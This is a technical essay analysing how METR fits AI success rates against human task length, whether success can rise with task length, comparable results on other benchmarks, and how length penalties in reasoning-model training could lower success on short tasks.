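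Removing the short failures makes the fitted curve steeper, which shortens the horizon. The extra successes would lengthen the horizon if the slope stayed the same, but for Opus 4.6 the steepening has the larger effect. METR found a substantial drop in the horizon only for this model, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

The regularization error that METR corrected in March worked the same way. The penalty pulled every slope towards zero, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so flattening the curve raises the predicted success rate on them, and the fit compensates by shortening the horizon.

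If a model near the top of the suite became worse at short tasks and stayed the same on long ones, its reported 50% horizon could go up. Its 80% horizon would probably go down, which is a reason to look at both. The relevant failures may be on tasks that take several minutes rather than several seconds, since METR also found that dropping the SWAA questions changed horizons by less than 10%.

### Other curves, and which of them can rise

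METR also tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve:

| Curve | How it differs from METR's logistic | Free to rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with a shared slope | Uses one slope for all models | No |
| Logistic with a ceiling | Multiplies every prediction by 0.995, so some failures are always expected | No |
| Beta-binomial with a ceiling | Also allows runs of one model on one task to go together | No |
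| Cauchy | Expects many more failures on very short tasks | No |
| Weibull | Uses the survival curve that Hamilton fitted | No |
| Logistic by least squares | Minimises squared error, so surprising failures cost less | No |
| Cauchy by least squares | Combines the Cauchy curve with squared error | No |
| Monotone spline | Joins smooth pieces into a flexible falling curve | No |
| Isotonic regression | Takes any shape that never rises | No |
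| Local linear regression (LOESS) | Fits a separate line around each length, using half of the data | Yes |
| Rolling average | Averages tasks within a factor of two of each length | Yes |

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable choices among these curves, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other models varied less. The differences usually stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which are very wide.

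To compare the curves, METR fitted each one with one task family left out at a time, then predicted each model's success on that family. Leaving out whole families matters because tasks within a family are often so similar that a model's results on some of them predict its results on the others. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. A shared slope also means that no two fitted curves can cross, so this choice builds in the ranking claim as well as monotonicity.

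LOESS, which can rise as tasks get longer, did about as well as the Weibull and most of the logistic curves. This is some evidence against a large, broad reversal, but not strong evidence against a narrow one, because LOESS uses half of the data for every estimate and would largely smooth away a dip that affected only a few tasks.

With more data, METR would prefer a curve that also rules out a reversal. In its January note on the method's limits, it recommended a spline constrained never to rise as tasks get longer, at least for measuring high success rates. It hadn't adopted one because it had too few tasks, wanted an easily understood method, and needed about 300,000 fits to calculate its results and their uncertainty. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) refit 18 models with isotonic regression and reported about 8% lower squared error on held-out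 data than with the logistic curve. That is evidence against the logistic shape, but isotonic regression doesn't allow a rise either.

Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench show how any of these smooth falling curves could hide differences between kinds of task. At a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4, the standard curve predicts about 56% success on eight-hour tasks. METR lists four eight-hour RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always pass. Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and the fourth 86% of the time. Removing all the public tasks, which include every RE-Bench task, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the model is simply very good at optimisation problems. Four tasks of one kind can't establish a reversal, but they do show that the model's success at eight hours depends heavily on the kind of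 task.

### Errors in the human times

The curve also treats each task's human time as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but a statistician who works with METR said in a discussion of another analysis that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had any timings.

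The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to end up among them. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Errors in the recorded times also mix easy and hard tasks together at each recorded length, which flattens the curve and lowers 80% horizons.

METR tried two corrections. Capping every human time at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. For the second, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. The shared-slope curve's estimate changed much less, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two curves nearly agreed after correction. METR warns that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

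With LOESS, the same procedure sometimes gave no 50% horizon, because the curve fitted to lengths with extra error never dropped to 50%. A logistic curve with a positive slope always reaches 50% somewhere, even if that point is beyond all of the tasks.

A factor-of-three error in task length can move a task from 10 minutes to 30, which can blur a real reversal between those lengths or create a false one. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. A model that solved only the easy version would seem to have failed the shorter task and solved the longer one. With a handful of tasks in each band, a few errors like this could make average success appear to rise with task length.

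### Learning difficulty from the results

Another approach is to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' own results. Item-response theory, developed for educational testing, does this by giving each person an ability and each question a difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues describe their method as a variant that replaces the estimated difficulty with the log of human time. They therefore assume that longer tasks are harder, which researchers can check with an item-response model that estimates difficulty from results.

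*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates difficulties in this way and finds that they vary widely among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. If the variation is normally distributed, a random 15-minute task is harder for models than a random one-hour task about a quarter of the time. This is compatible with monotonicity because the longer tasks are still harder on average.

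METR staff thought part of this variation was error in the human times. The METR statistician had built a similar model that treated timed and estimated tasks separately. For recent leading models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's version, averaged over all tasks of a given length, gave much shorter ones. So estimates of reliability on short tasks depend heavily on how the analyst handles the variation.

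The unexplained variation also has a pattern. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec compared METR's fitted predictions with the actual results and found groups of tasks on which models did unexpectedly well or badly together. A more complex curve removed a similar pattern among models but not the one among tasks. Ududec wasn't sure of the cause, but it could simply be the mix of tasks in the suite, which can also produce a reversal.

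### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian published the most detailed study of the curve's shape, using 228 tasks and 26 models. They state the assumption openly. In their definition, a model's horizon at success rate q is the human time at which its success curve equals q:

horizon(q) = p⁻¹(q)

The success curve p is assumed to strictly decrease with task length, so that it has an inverse. Without this assumption, the curve could fall below 50% at 40 minutes, rise above it at 90 minutes and fall below it again at three hours, giving the model three 50% horizons.

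Nguyen and Fithian tried two alternatives to a shared-slope logistic curve. The simpler one replaces the straight line in log human time with a monotone spline, so that difficulty can increase quickly over some lengths and slowly over others. METR had tried splines without success, but it had fitted a separate one to each model, whereas Nguyen and Fithian fitted one shape to all of them. The other alternative, an item-response model, combines the same kind of spline with extra difficulty for particular tasks and task families.

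Both alternatives predicted held-out data better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures, though much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three fits are nearly identical.

Both curves are nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are roughly equally hard for models, so moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The flat stretch also weakens inferences about short tasks. For a model that passes half of its 30-minute tasks, a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 88% success at three minutes. If the true curve is nearly flat there, the actual success rate is only a little above 50%.

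Part of the explanation may be that human time is a poor measure of difficulty in this range, since people can spend much of a short task reading the instructions.

The item-response model also allows for correlation between an AI model's repeated runs on the same task. If runs were independent and the logistic predictions were right, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on eight tasks, and a band with six tasks is a small sample however many times METR runs each task.

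Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of model ability, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own item-response model do. They suggest that METR's horizons may measure general ability on the suite rather than the length of task a model can do. This fits the earlier argument about accuracy, because in a basic Rasch model the estimate of ability depends only on how many tasks an AI model passes.

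A nearly flat stretch is consistent with monotonicity, which only forbids success from rising as tasks get longer. But a flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's spline can hide a reversal, because the spline doesn't allow difficulty to fall with length. Suppose a model's real success rates in three successive length bands, with equal numbers of tasks, are 70%, 50% and 60%. The closest fit that never rises, by squared error, is 70%, 55% and 55%, which replaces the rise with a flat stretch.

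Their flat stretch could therefore be a real plateau or a modest reversal that the constraint flattened. Nguyen and Fithian also plot observed success rates, which can rise with task length, but they group tasks into bands that each cover a fourfold range of human time. Only about two bands fit between 2 and 30 minutes, too few to show a dip within the stretch. The error bars on those rates are calculated as if every run were independent, so they are too narrow to show whether a small difference between bands is real.

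## Success by task length outside METR's software tasks

METR's suite is almost all software, so even a perfectly measured curve would not show how success varies with task length in other work. In other domains, results range from a steeper fall in success than METR found to almost no fall. Much of the difference depends on what task "length" measures.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

For its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR reused published scores from nine benchmarks. Where scores were broken down by task or difficulty level, it could fit a slope for each model and exclude benchmarks on which most slopes were below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. Where only a total score was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its software suite, to calculate the horizon, so those results don't show whether success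 falls with task length.

Success fell steeply as task length increased on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, mostly because of how the problems are labelled. METR assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, using a rule of thumb from one researcher's interview practice. For the slope to match the one on METR's software suite, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the five times METR assigned. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length.

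On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the time humans took to answer a question seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo fairly well, but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly. When a model answers most questions correctly, its few remaining failures may come from faulty answer keys, which METR proposed to check. A flat curve on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how task length affects success.

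Success on questions about videos also fell slowly with length. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last one minute and 40 minutes, the log-odds of success fall by roughly 0.15 each time video length doubles. METR extrapolated that the model would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, and it left the benchmark out of its main analysis.

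Other video benchmarks gave similar results. Length barely affected success on LVBench. On LongVideoBench, GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% from the shortest videos to the longest, and models usually did worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on videos of 15 to 60 seconds. METR doesn't give the size of this reversal or say whether the two groups contain the same kinds of question, so a difference in question types could explain it.

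METR also checked whether long irrelevant stretches of video were obscuring a real effect. CG-Bench marks the video segments needed to answer each question. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions, and the model's success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the marked length (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3).

METR's explanation is that a question about a long video doesn't need more steps than a question about a short one. People can also skip around in a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they would take to answer. METR couldn't find human times for these questions, so the video results don't show how success varies with human time.

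Price is also a poor proxy for task length. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR reports no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the skills involved seem close to those in its own task suite.

In self-driving, by contrast, monotonicity is true almost by definition, which is not the case for most benchmarks. METR counts an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task. An uninterrupted hour contains an uninterrupted ten minutes, so under the same conditions a car can't succeed more often on long drives than on short ones.

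### Two-minute tasks and hour-long tasks

OSWorld tests whether an AI system can do simple jobs on a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Ho reported in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that people succeeded on about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. The best system on the leaderboard, UI-TARS-1.5, scored 42.5%. At the time, the best models passed about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's software suite. Pooling the two benchmarks would have shown success rising from about 42% at two minutes to about 50% at an hour.

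The mix of tasks fully explains this reversal, since the short tasks are all screen work and the long ones are all software. The comparison also involves different AI systems. It is good evidence against inferring success in one kind of work from success in another, but it provides no evidence about whether success falls with task length within either kind.

Human completion time seems to leave out much of what made OSWorld hard for AI systems. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures, often after the system had planned the right steps. Clicking the right button takes a person almost no time. METR doubts that inaccurate clicks fully explain the short horizons on OSWorld, because systems also had short horizons on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page directly.

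These scores are out of date. Ho expected the best systems to pass 85% on OSWorld by the end of 2025. METR found that computer-use horizons were roughly two years behind software horizons but growing about as fast. The gap may have closed since then.

METR's estimate that computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter also relies on the assumed slope of 0.6, because METR had no task-by-task results for OSWorld or WebArena. Getting those results was first on its list of future experiments.

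### Occupational tasks rated by workers

The largest study outside software found that success rates varied little with task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write realistic examples of about 150 words with all the necessary information. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example in at most 700 words.

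People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Mertens and colleagues didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, with a median human time of 2.75 hours.

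The models' answers scored at least 7 in 60% of cases. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate. That is a slope of 0.08 per doubling, well below both METR's cutoff of 0.25 and the slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's software tasks.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted separate curves for 22 groups of occupations. Success fell significantly with length in half of them. In five groups the estimate pointed upwards:

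| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Change in log-odds per tenfold human time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | +0.05 | 0.18 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | +0.06 | 0.19 |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 355 | 66.8% | +0.07 | 0.25 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | +0.07 | 0.20 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | +0.21 | 0.43 |

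None of these rises is close to significant. The standard error for farming is twice the size of the estimate, so the result is compatible with a moderate fall or a large rise. These five groups give no real evidence of a reversal, but they don't rule one out.

The results for single models are less clear. Mertens and colleagues fitted each model separately to see whether pooling had hidden steep curves. With few exceptions, the separate curves were no steeper than the pooled one, but this doesn't show whether any of the 41 curves rises slightly. The curves fell somewhat more steeply for larger models than for smaller ones (0.32 against 0.23 per tenfold increase in task length), because the larger models' advantage was greatest on short tasks. Models from 2025 beat earlier ones by about the same amount at every length.

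The mix of occupations makes the overall curve steeper, because engineering and computing tasks tend to be long and models do worse on them than on the shorter tasks in healthcare support. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within occupations, the slope shrank from about 0.25 to 0.17 per tenfold increase in task length, so the mix accounted for about a third of an already small fall in success.

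The curve is much flatter than METR's. Mertens and colleagues refitted the data of Kwa and colleagues in the same way and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length. Dropping the shortest tasks reduced it only to 0.99, so the lack of very short tasks in their own data doesn't explain the difference. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference, which is implausibly large. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that their tasks are more varied and have less clear-cut answers.

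The study's format probably matters too. Even in computing occupations, the closest to METR's tasks, the slope was only 0.29 per tenfold increase. A 20-hour job that can be described in 150 words, needs no files and ends in a 700-word answer may not take a model many more steps than a one-hour job in the same format. If so, the curve is flat for much the same reason as the video curves. Random disagreement among raters would flatten it further by pulling every success rate towards the middle. Mertens and colleagues think this noise is unlikely to matter much, but they didn't have several people rate the same answer to measure it.

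### What a nearly flat curve means for a horizon

On a nearly flat success curve, tiny changes in success move the horizon a long way:

| Slope per doubling | Drop in success when a task at the 50% horizon doubles in length | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (METR's software tasks) | 15 points | 5 |
| 0.25 (METR's cutoff) | 6 points | 47 |
| 0.08 (occupational tasks) | 2 points | about 140,000 |

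The pooled curve from Mertens and colleagues reaches 50% success at about 100 hours and 80% at two or three seconds. Neither number is useful for describing the models, because only a tenth of the ratings concerned tasks longer than 25 hours and O*NET has no tasks lasting a few seconds.

Monotonicity holds along this curve but is of little practical use. If the models succeed on half of 100-hour tasks, monotonicity implies only that they succeed on at least half of ten-minute tasks. Their estimated success rate on ten-minute tasks, read from the curve, is 68%, far below the 94% that METR's usual slope gives for a model with a four-hour horizon.

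A flat curve also exaggerates progress measured in horizons. Among the leading models in the study, the task length that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's horizons. Over the same period, the success rate on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second measure, because on an almost flat curve even a negligible improvement produces a very short doubling time.

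### Mathematical problems on Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve by finding an insight and then writing a program. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems on 50 recent problems. They used the geometric mean of the five fastest human solve times as each problem's human time. The site measures time from when a problem is published rather than when someone starts work on it, so slower times may include hours or days spent on other things.

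Success falls more steeply with task length here than on METR's suite, where the usual slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had a 50% horizon of 4.28 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.35 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.8. The other models' horizons imply slopes from about 1 to 2.

These fits couldn't have shown a rise, because Holmes and Schmitt required the slope to be positive. They also sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted an exponential decay to each model's average success in the groups. The curves fit well, with a median R² of 0.92 across 22 model configurations, but they were forced to start at 100% success for a problem of zero length and could only fall from there. Holmes and Schmitt also dropped any group in which a model solved nothing, which would remove the evidence of a reversal if a model failed a whole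 group but solved some longer problems.

In a third, more informative check, Holmes and Schmitt let the curve start anywhere, and it still started close to 100% for most models, well above their average success. Success therefore does fall overall, though it could still rise in places. The exponential fitted GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 badly, and Holmes and Schmitt have no explanation for this. Each of those models attempted only about 30 problems, or five per group, so chance could easily produce an irregular curve.

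The mix of tasks is less of a concern than in METR's suite, because every problem asks for a single number and needs the same broad skills. But human time has a different meaning here. When the fastest solvers in the world take three hours on a problem, it is usually because the key idea is hard to find, not because the problem contains three hours of routine steps. So success may fall steeply mostly because the problems get harder, as on LiveCodeBench.

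The fall could also look steeper than it is if human solvers used AI. Holmes and Schmitt note that some of the fastest solves may have involved AI tools. People with such tools would be quickest on the problems that AI can solve, so those problems would have the shortest "human" times.

The horizons also depend heavily on which solvers' times are used. GPT-5.4's 50% horizon is 2.68 hours based on the fastest solver alone, but 107 hours based on the fastest 50, because many of them probably started late.

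Holmes and Schmitt's original question was about effort. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that as proofs get longer, the work an AI system needs to find them grows much faster than the work a person needs. On problems that a model solved at least half the time, the data mostly suggested the opposite. For GPT-5.4, problems that took people ten times as long took only about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. Success fell on problems that took people longer, even though the tokens used per correct answer grew fairly slowly. That growth may be slow because models spend a lot of tokens checking their answers even on easy problems.

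### Guiding a person through a task

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) fitted success curves that were free to rise with task length. It tested AI assistants that see through a person's smart glasses and tell the person what to do. A second AI model plays the person in a simulated environment, and a program checks whether the right objects end up in the right places. The 120 tasks come from six families of 20: step-by-step guidance, planning, describing scenes to blind users, everyday decisions, warning about mistakes and finding lost objects.

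Wang and colleagues tested eight models and measured each task's length by the number of actions in the best available reference solution. This count doesn't track human time, since walking to another room and picking up a cup each count as one action. Counting the model's own actions instead could make the tasks it fails look long, because a failing model may repeat itself until it reaches the step limit. The researchers rescaled the reference counts within each task family, from 0 for the shortest task to 1 for the longest.

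Success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with a 95% confidence interval from 29 to 58 points. Of the 48 curves, one for each model in each family, 45 fell. The other three each rest on 20 pass-or-fail results, so chance could easily explain their rise. The curves are logistic, so they couldn't show a dip in the middle.

The comparison is within families, so differences between families can't explain this steep fall. The simulated person completed every task when given ideal instructions, so it isn't the cause either. But tasks within a family still differ in more than length. Wang and colleagues warn that longer tasks may involve more searching, more objects, more changes to keep track of or stricter safety rules, and that their result doesn't show that length itself causes failure. They also call the result provisional because they had to reconstruct some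 of the data from saved records.

Results on the same benchmark suggest that reversals across domains, like the one between OSWorld and software in 2025, still occur. In one of the warning tasks, the assistant has to remember that a fridge and a window are open and say so before the person leaves home. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the 12 models in the main test, succeeded on only half of the tasks in that family. Wang and colleagues give no human times, but remembering an open window is not a long task. METR had by then measured a software horizon of at least 16 hours for an earlier Anthropic model.

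## When a reward for short solutions hurts short tasks more than long ones

The rises in success with task length described so far could all be due to chance or differences between kinds of task. Training could produce a more systematic rise. Developers often reward models for solving tasks with less effort. If that led a model to stop too early on short tasks but not on long ones, its success could rise with task length.

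### Why developers reward brevity

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the developer pays to generate every token. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, point out that some of this cost grows with the square of the text's length, so a company may have to run its model at a loss to match a competitor. Long reasoning also makes users wait longer and uses more energy.

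Much of the reasoning is unnecessary. When Arora and Zanette asked a small reasoning model for the sum of 1 and 1, it wrote more than a page, checking the answer with apples, binary numbers and the axioms of arithmetic. After training with a strong length penalty, it answered in a few lines. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) cite reports of models using over 10,000 tokens to add 2 and 3.

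Shorter answers can also allow more attempts in the same time. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cut a small model's average time per answer on competition problems from 59 seconds to 12. The resulting model could write 128 answers in parallel in 52 seconds, less time than the original needed for one.

These methods are also used outside small experiments. Arora and Zanette note that the technical report for Moonshot AI's model Kimi k1.5 describes a length penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses one that depends on the difficulty of the problem.

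### How a length penalty enters the reward

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each training problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A length penalty lowers this reward as the answer gets longer. Designs differ mainly in how heavily they penalize extra length on different problems.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes a uniform penalty that subtracts α · L / L_max from the reward, where L is the length of the answer, L_max is the maximum length and α is the same for every problem. An extra thousand tokens therefore reduces the reward by the same amount on an easy problem as on a hard one.

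Arora and Zanette instead compare each answer with the model's other correct answers to the same problem:

reward = correct · (1 − α · σ(z))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, σ is the logistic function from METR's curve, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the model's average correct answer to the same problem. Measuring length this way avoids penalizing hard problems more just because they need longer reasoning. But cutting an answer from 200 tokens to 100 can raise the reward as much as cutting another from 20,000 to 10,000, though it saves far fewer tokens.

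Other penalties get heavier as problems get easier for the model. Xiang and colleagues multiply the length penalty by the solve rate, the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed. *Apriel-Reasoner* also uses the solve rate, but only to scale the penalty on correct answers that come close to the maximum length. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, lists further designs that adjust the penalty to the model's accuracy. It also describes the penalty in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), which is lighter on long answers. The usual motive is to save tokens where the model uses more than it needs. According to *ORION* (2025), fixed token budgets often make models reason too little on hard problems and too much on easy ones.

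A developer can also simply set a limit. Liu and colleagues gave no reward for answers longer than 4,000 tokens.

Discounting has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. It multiplies a reward that arrives after k steps by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.95, a success after 10 steps is worth 0.60 and one after 50 steps is worth 0.08. Discounting is common in training agents that act over many steps, and *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it.

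### What the penalty does to success

A toy model helps to show when this pressure could cause a reversal. The numbers are invented and none of these studies uses the model. Suppose that with effort L, an AI model succeeds at a task with probability

success(L) = a · (1 − e^(−L/c))

The ceiling a is the success rate with unlimited effort, and c measures how much effort the task needs. A model that uses c units of effort reaches 63% of its ceiling, and one that uses 3c reaches 95%.

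Now suppose that training finds the level of effort with the highest expected reward. Under a fixed penalty of λ per unit of effort, that means maximising success(L) − λL. More work pays until one extra unit adds only λ to the chance of success, which happens when

(a/c) · e^(−L/c) = λ

At that point a · e^(−L/c) equals λc, so the success rate is a − λc. The success rate drops more on tasks that need more effort. If λc is at least a, the best policy is not to try.

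A penalty of κ/c per unit is smaller on tasks that need more effort. (This κ is unrelated to the Weibull shape parameter.) Replacing λ with κ/c gives a success rate of a − κ, so the penalty lowers the success rate by κ on every task. Under discounting at rate δ, the model maximises e^(−δL) · success(L), and the best policy succeeds at rate a/(1 + δc). Penalising only correct answers works much like discounting, because it multiplies the chance of success by a factor that shrinks with effort.

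The table applies these formulas to three tasks:

| | Short task (a = 0.99, c = 1) | Long task (a = 0.80, c = 10) | Short for people, laborious for the model (a = 0.99, c = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.01 | 98% | 70% | 59% |
| Penalty proportional to 1/c, κ = 0.1 | 89% | 70% | 89% |
| Discounting, δ = 0.01 | 98% | 73% | 71% |

If longer tasks need more effort and have lower ceilings, all three kinds of pressure keep the order. The fixed penalty and discounting also widen the gap between the first two tasks. If the fixed penalty rose to 0.08, the model would stop attempting the long task but still complete the short one 91% of the time. The order holds for any curve with diminishing returns, not just the exponential, provided that a scales its height and c stretches it sideways.

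Arora and Zanette prove a more optimistic result, that a length penalty on correct answers need not reduce accuracy. Their proof assumes that the model can learn a separate set of answers for each problem and can produce at least one correct answer to every problem. Since even a long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, the best policy gives only correct answers and keeps them as short as it can. In the toy model, the model has to decide how long to work before it knows whether the work will succeed. That seems closer to what happens on a new problem, while the proof better describes problems the model has already practised.

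### A heavier penalty on easy tasks

A model can succeed less often on short tasks than on long ones if the penalty is much heavier on tasks that it usually solves. In the table, a fixed penalty of 0.01 leaves success at 98% on the short task and 70% on the long one. If the penalty on the short task alone rises to 0.3, success there falls to 69%, just below the rate on the long task.

In general, with subscripts for the short and long task, a reversal requires

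λ_short · c_short − λ_long · c_long > a_short − a_long

In the example, this is 0.30 − 0.10 > 0.99 − 0.80. The penalty per unit of effort has to be about 30 times as high on the short task because that task needs so little effort.

Penalties scaled by solve rate are larger on short tasks, but they are unlikely to push success there below success on long tasks. A penalty proportional to solve rate is only 1.4 times as large at 98% success as at 70%, and it shrinks as success falls. The example holds the short task's penalty at 0.3 even after its success rate drops below the long task's, when a proportional penalty would be smaller on the short task. In the toy model, if the penalty is b times the current solve rate, success settles at a/(1 + bc). This is the same formula as for discounting, so success remains higher on the short task.

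A reversal of this kind therefore needs a penalty that doesn't adjust. This could happen if a developer measured solve rates only once, before training, or set each task's token budget by how long the task takes people. The penalty also can't adjust after training, so the model might answer too quickly when a new task resembles the easy training tasks but contains a difficulty they lacked. This last case seems the most plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

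The training algorithm can also make the push for shorter answers strongest on easy problems. Many developers use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Correctness accounts for most of the difference when some attempts fail. But when all of them succeed, as they often do on easy problems, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division makes a tiny length penalty affect training as much as a large one. Arora and Zanette consider a case where all answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer then gets a normalised score of √3, whatever the value of α. When they trained a model this way, its answers shortened quickly and its accuracy fell sharply, so they left the division out of their method.

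This may explain why a model's token use fell by about half when Xiang and colleagues trained it using GRPO with a very small length penalty. The penalty coefficient was one ten-millionth, so even a 10,000-token answer would lose only about a thousandth of the reward.

Failures limit the damage, because attempts are then compared on correctness as well as length. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 98% of the time gets all of them right in 72% of cases. At 90% success, this happens in 19% of cases, and at 70% in fewer than 1%. So this effect could plausibly lower a model's success rate on easy problems by several points, but a 30-point drop would be surprising.

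### Short tasks that need a lot of effort from the model

A uniform penalty can also cause a reversal if a task that is short for people takes the model a lot of work. The last column of the table describes such a task. Without a penalty, the model succeeds on 99% of attempts, compared with 80% on the long task. A uniform penalty of 0.01 lowers these rates to 59% and 70%, which reverses the order. Discounting also reverses it, but narrowly. A penalty proportional to 1/c doesn't, because it is smaller for tasks that take the model more work.

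Some tasks that involve using a computer with a mouse might be like this, since a model may need several screenshots and corrections to make one click. With these ceilings and a fixed penalty of 0.01, the order changes only once the short task needs about three times as much effort as the long one.

On average, though, tasks that take people longer probably take models more effort too, as they did for GPT-5.4 on Project Euler. Exceptions would have to be common among a benchmark's short tasks to reverse this average trend.

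### Experiments in which easy problems lost the most

Arora and Zanette provide the clearest evidence that a length penalty can hurt easy problems more. They trained two reasoning models, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems in order of increasing difficulty. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, MATH500 contains harder ones, and AIME 2024 comes from a competition for strong secondary-school students. The table compares training without a length penalty (α = 0) with training under the strongest one (α = 0.4):

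| Model and test set | Success without penalty | Success with strongest penalty | Change in points | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 82.3% | −11.3 | 1,346 → 106 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 92.7% | 83.3% | −9.4 | 3,340 → 1,719 |
| 7B, AIME | 53.7% | 51.3% | −2.4 | 11,725 → 9,832 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 85.8% | 68.9% | −16.9 | 1,283 → 151 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 85.3% | 73.0% | −12.3 | 3,469 → 1,716 |
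| 1.5B, AIME | 29.7% | 26.3% | −3.4 | 13,097 → 8,879 |

Both models lost the most accuracy on GSM8K, the easiest set, where the penalty cut tokens by about 90%. AIME has only 30 problems, so its small losses could be noise, but with ten attempts per problem, a loss as large as the one on GSM8K would probably have been visible.

On GSM8K, raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 saved the 7B model a further 143 tokens per problem but lowered its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. One might expect this from a penalty that compares each answer with the model's other answers, since it keeps rewarding cuts after the answers are already short.

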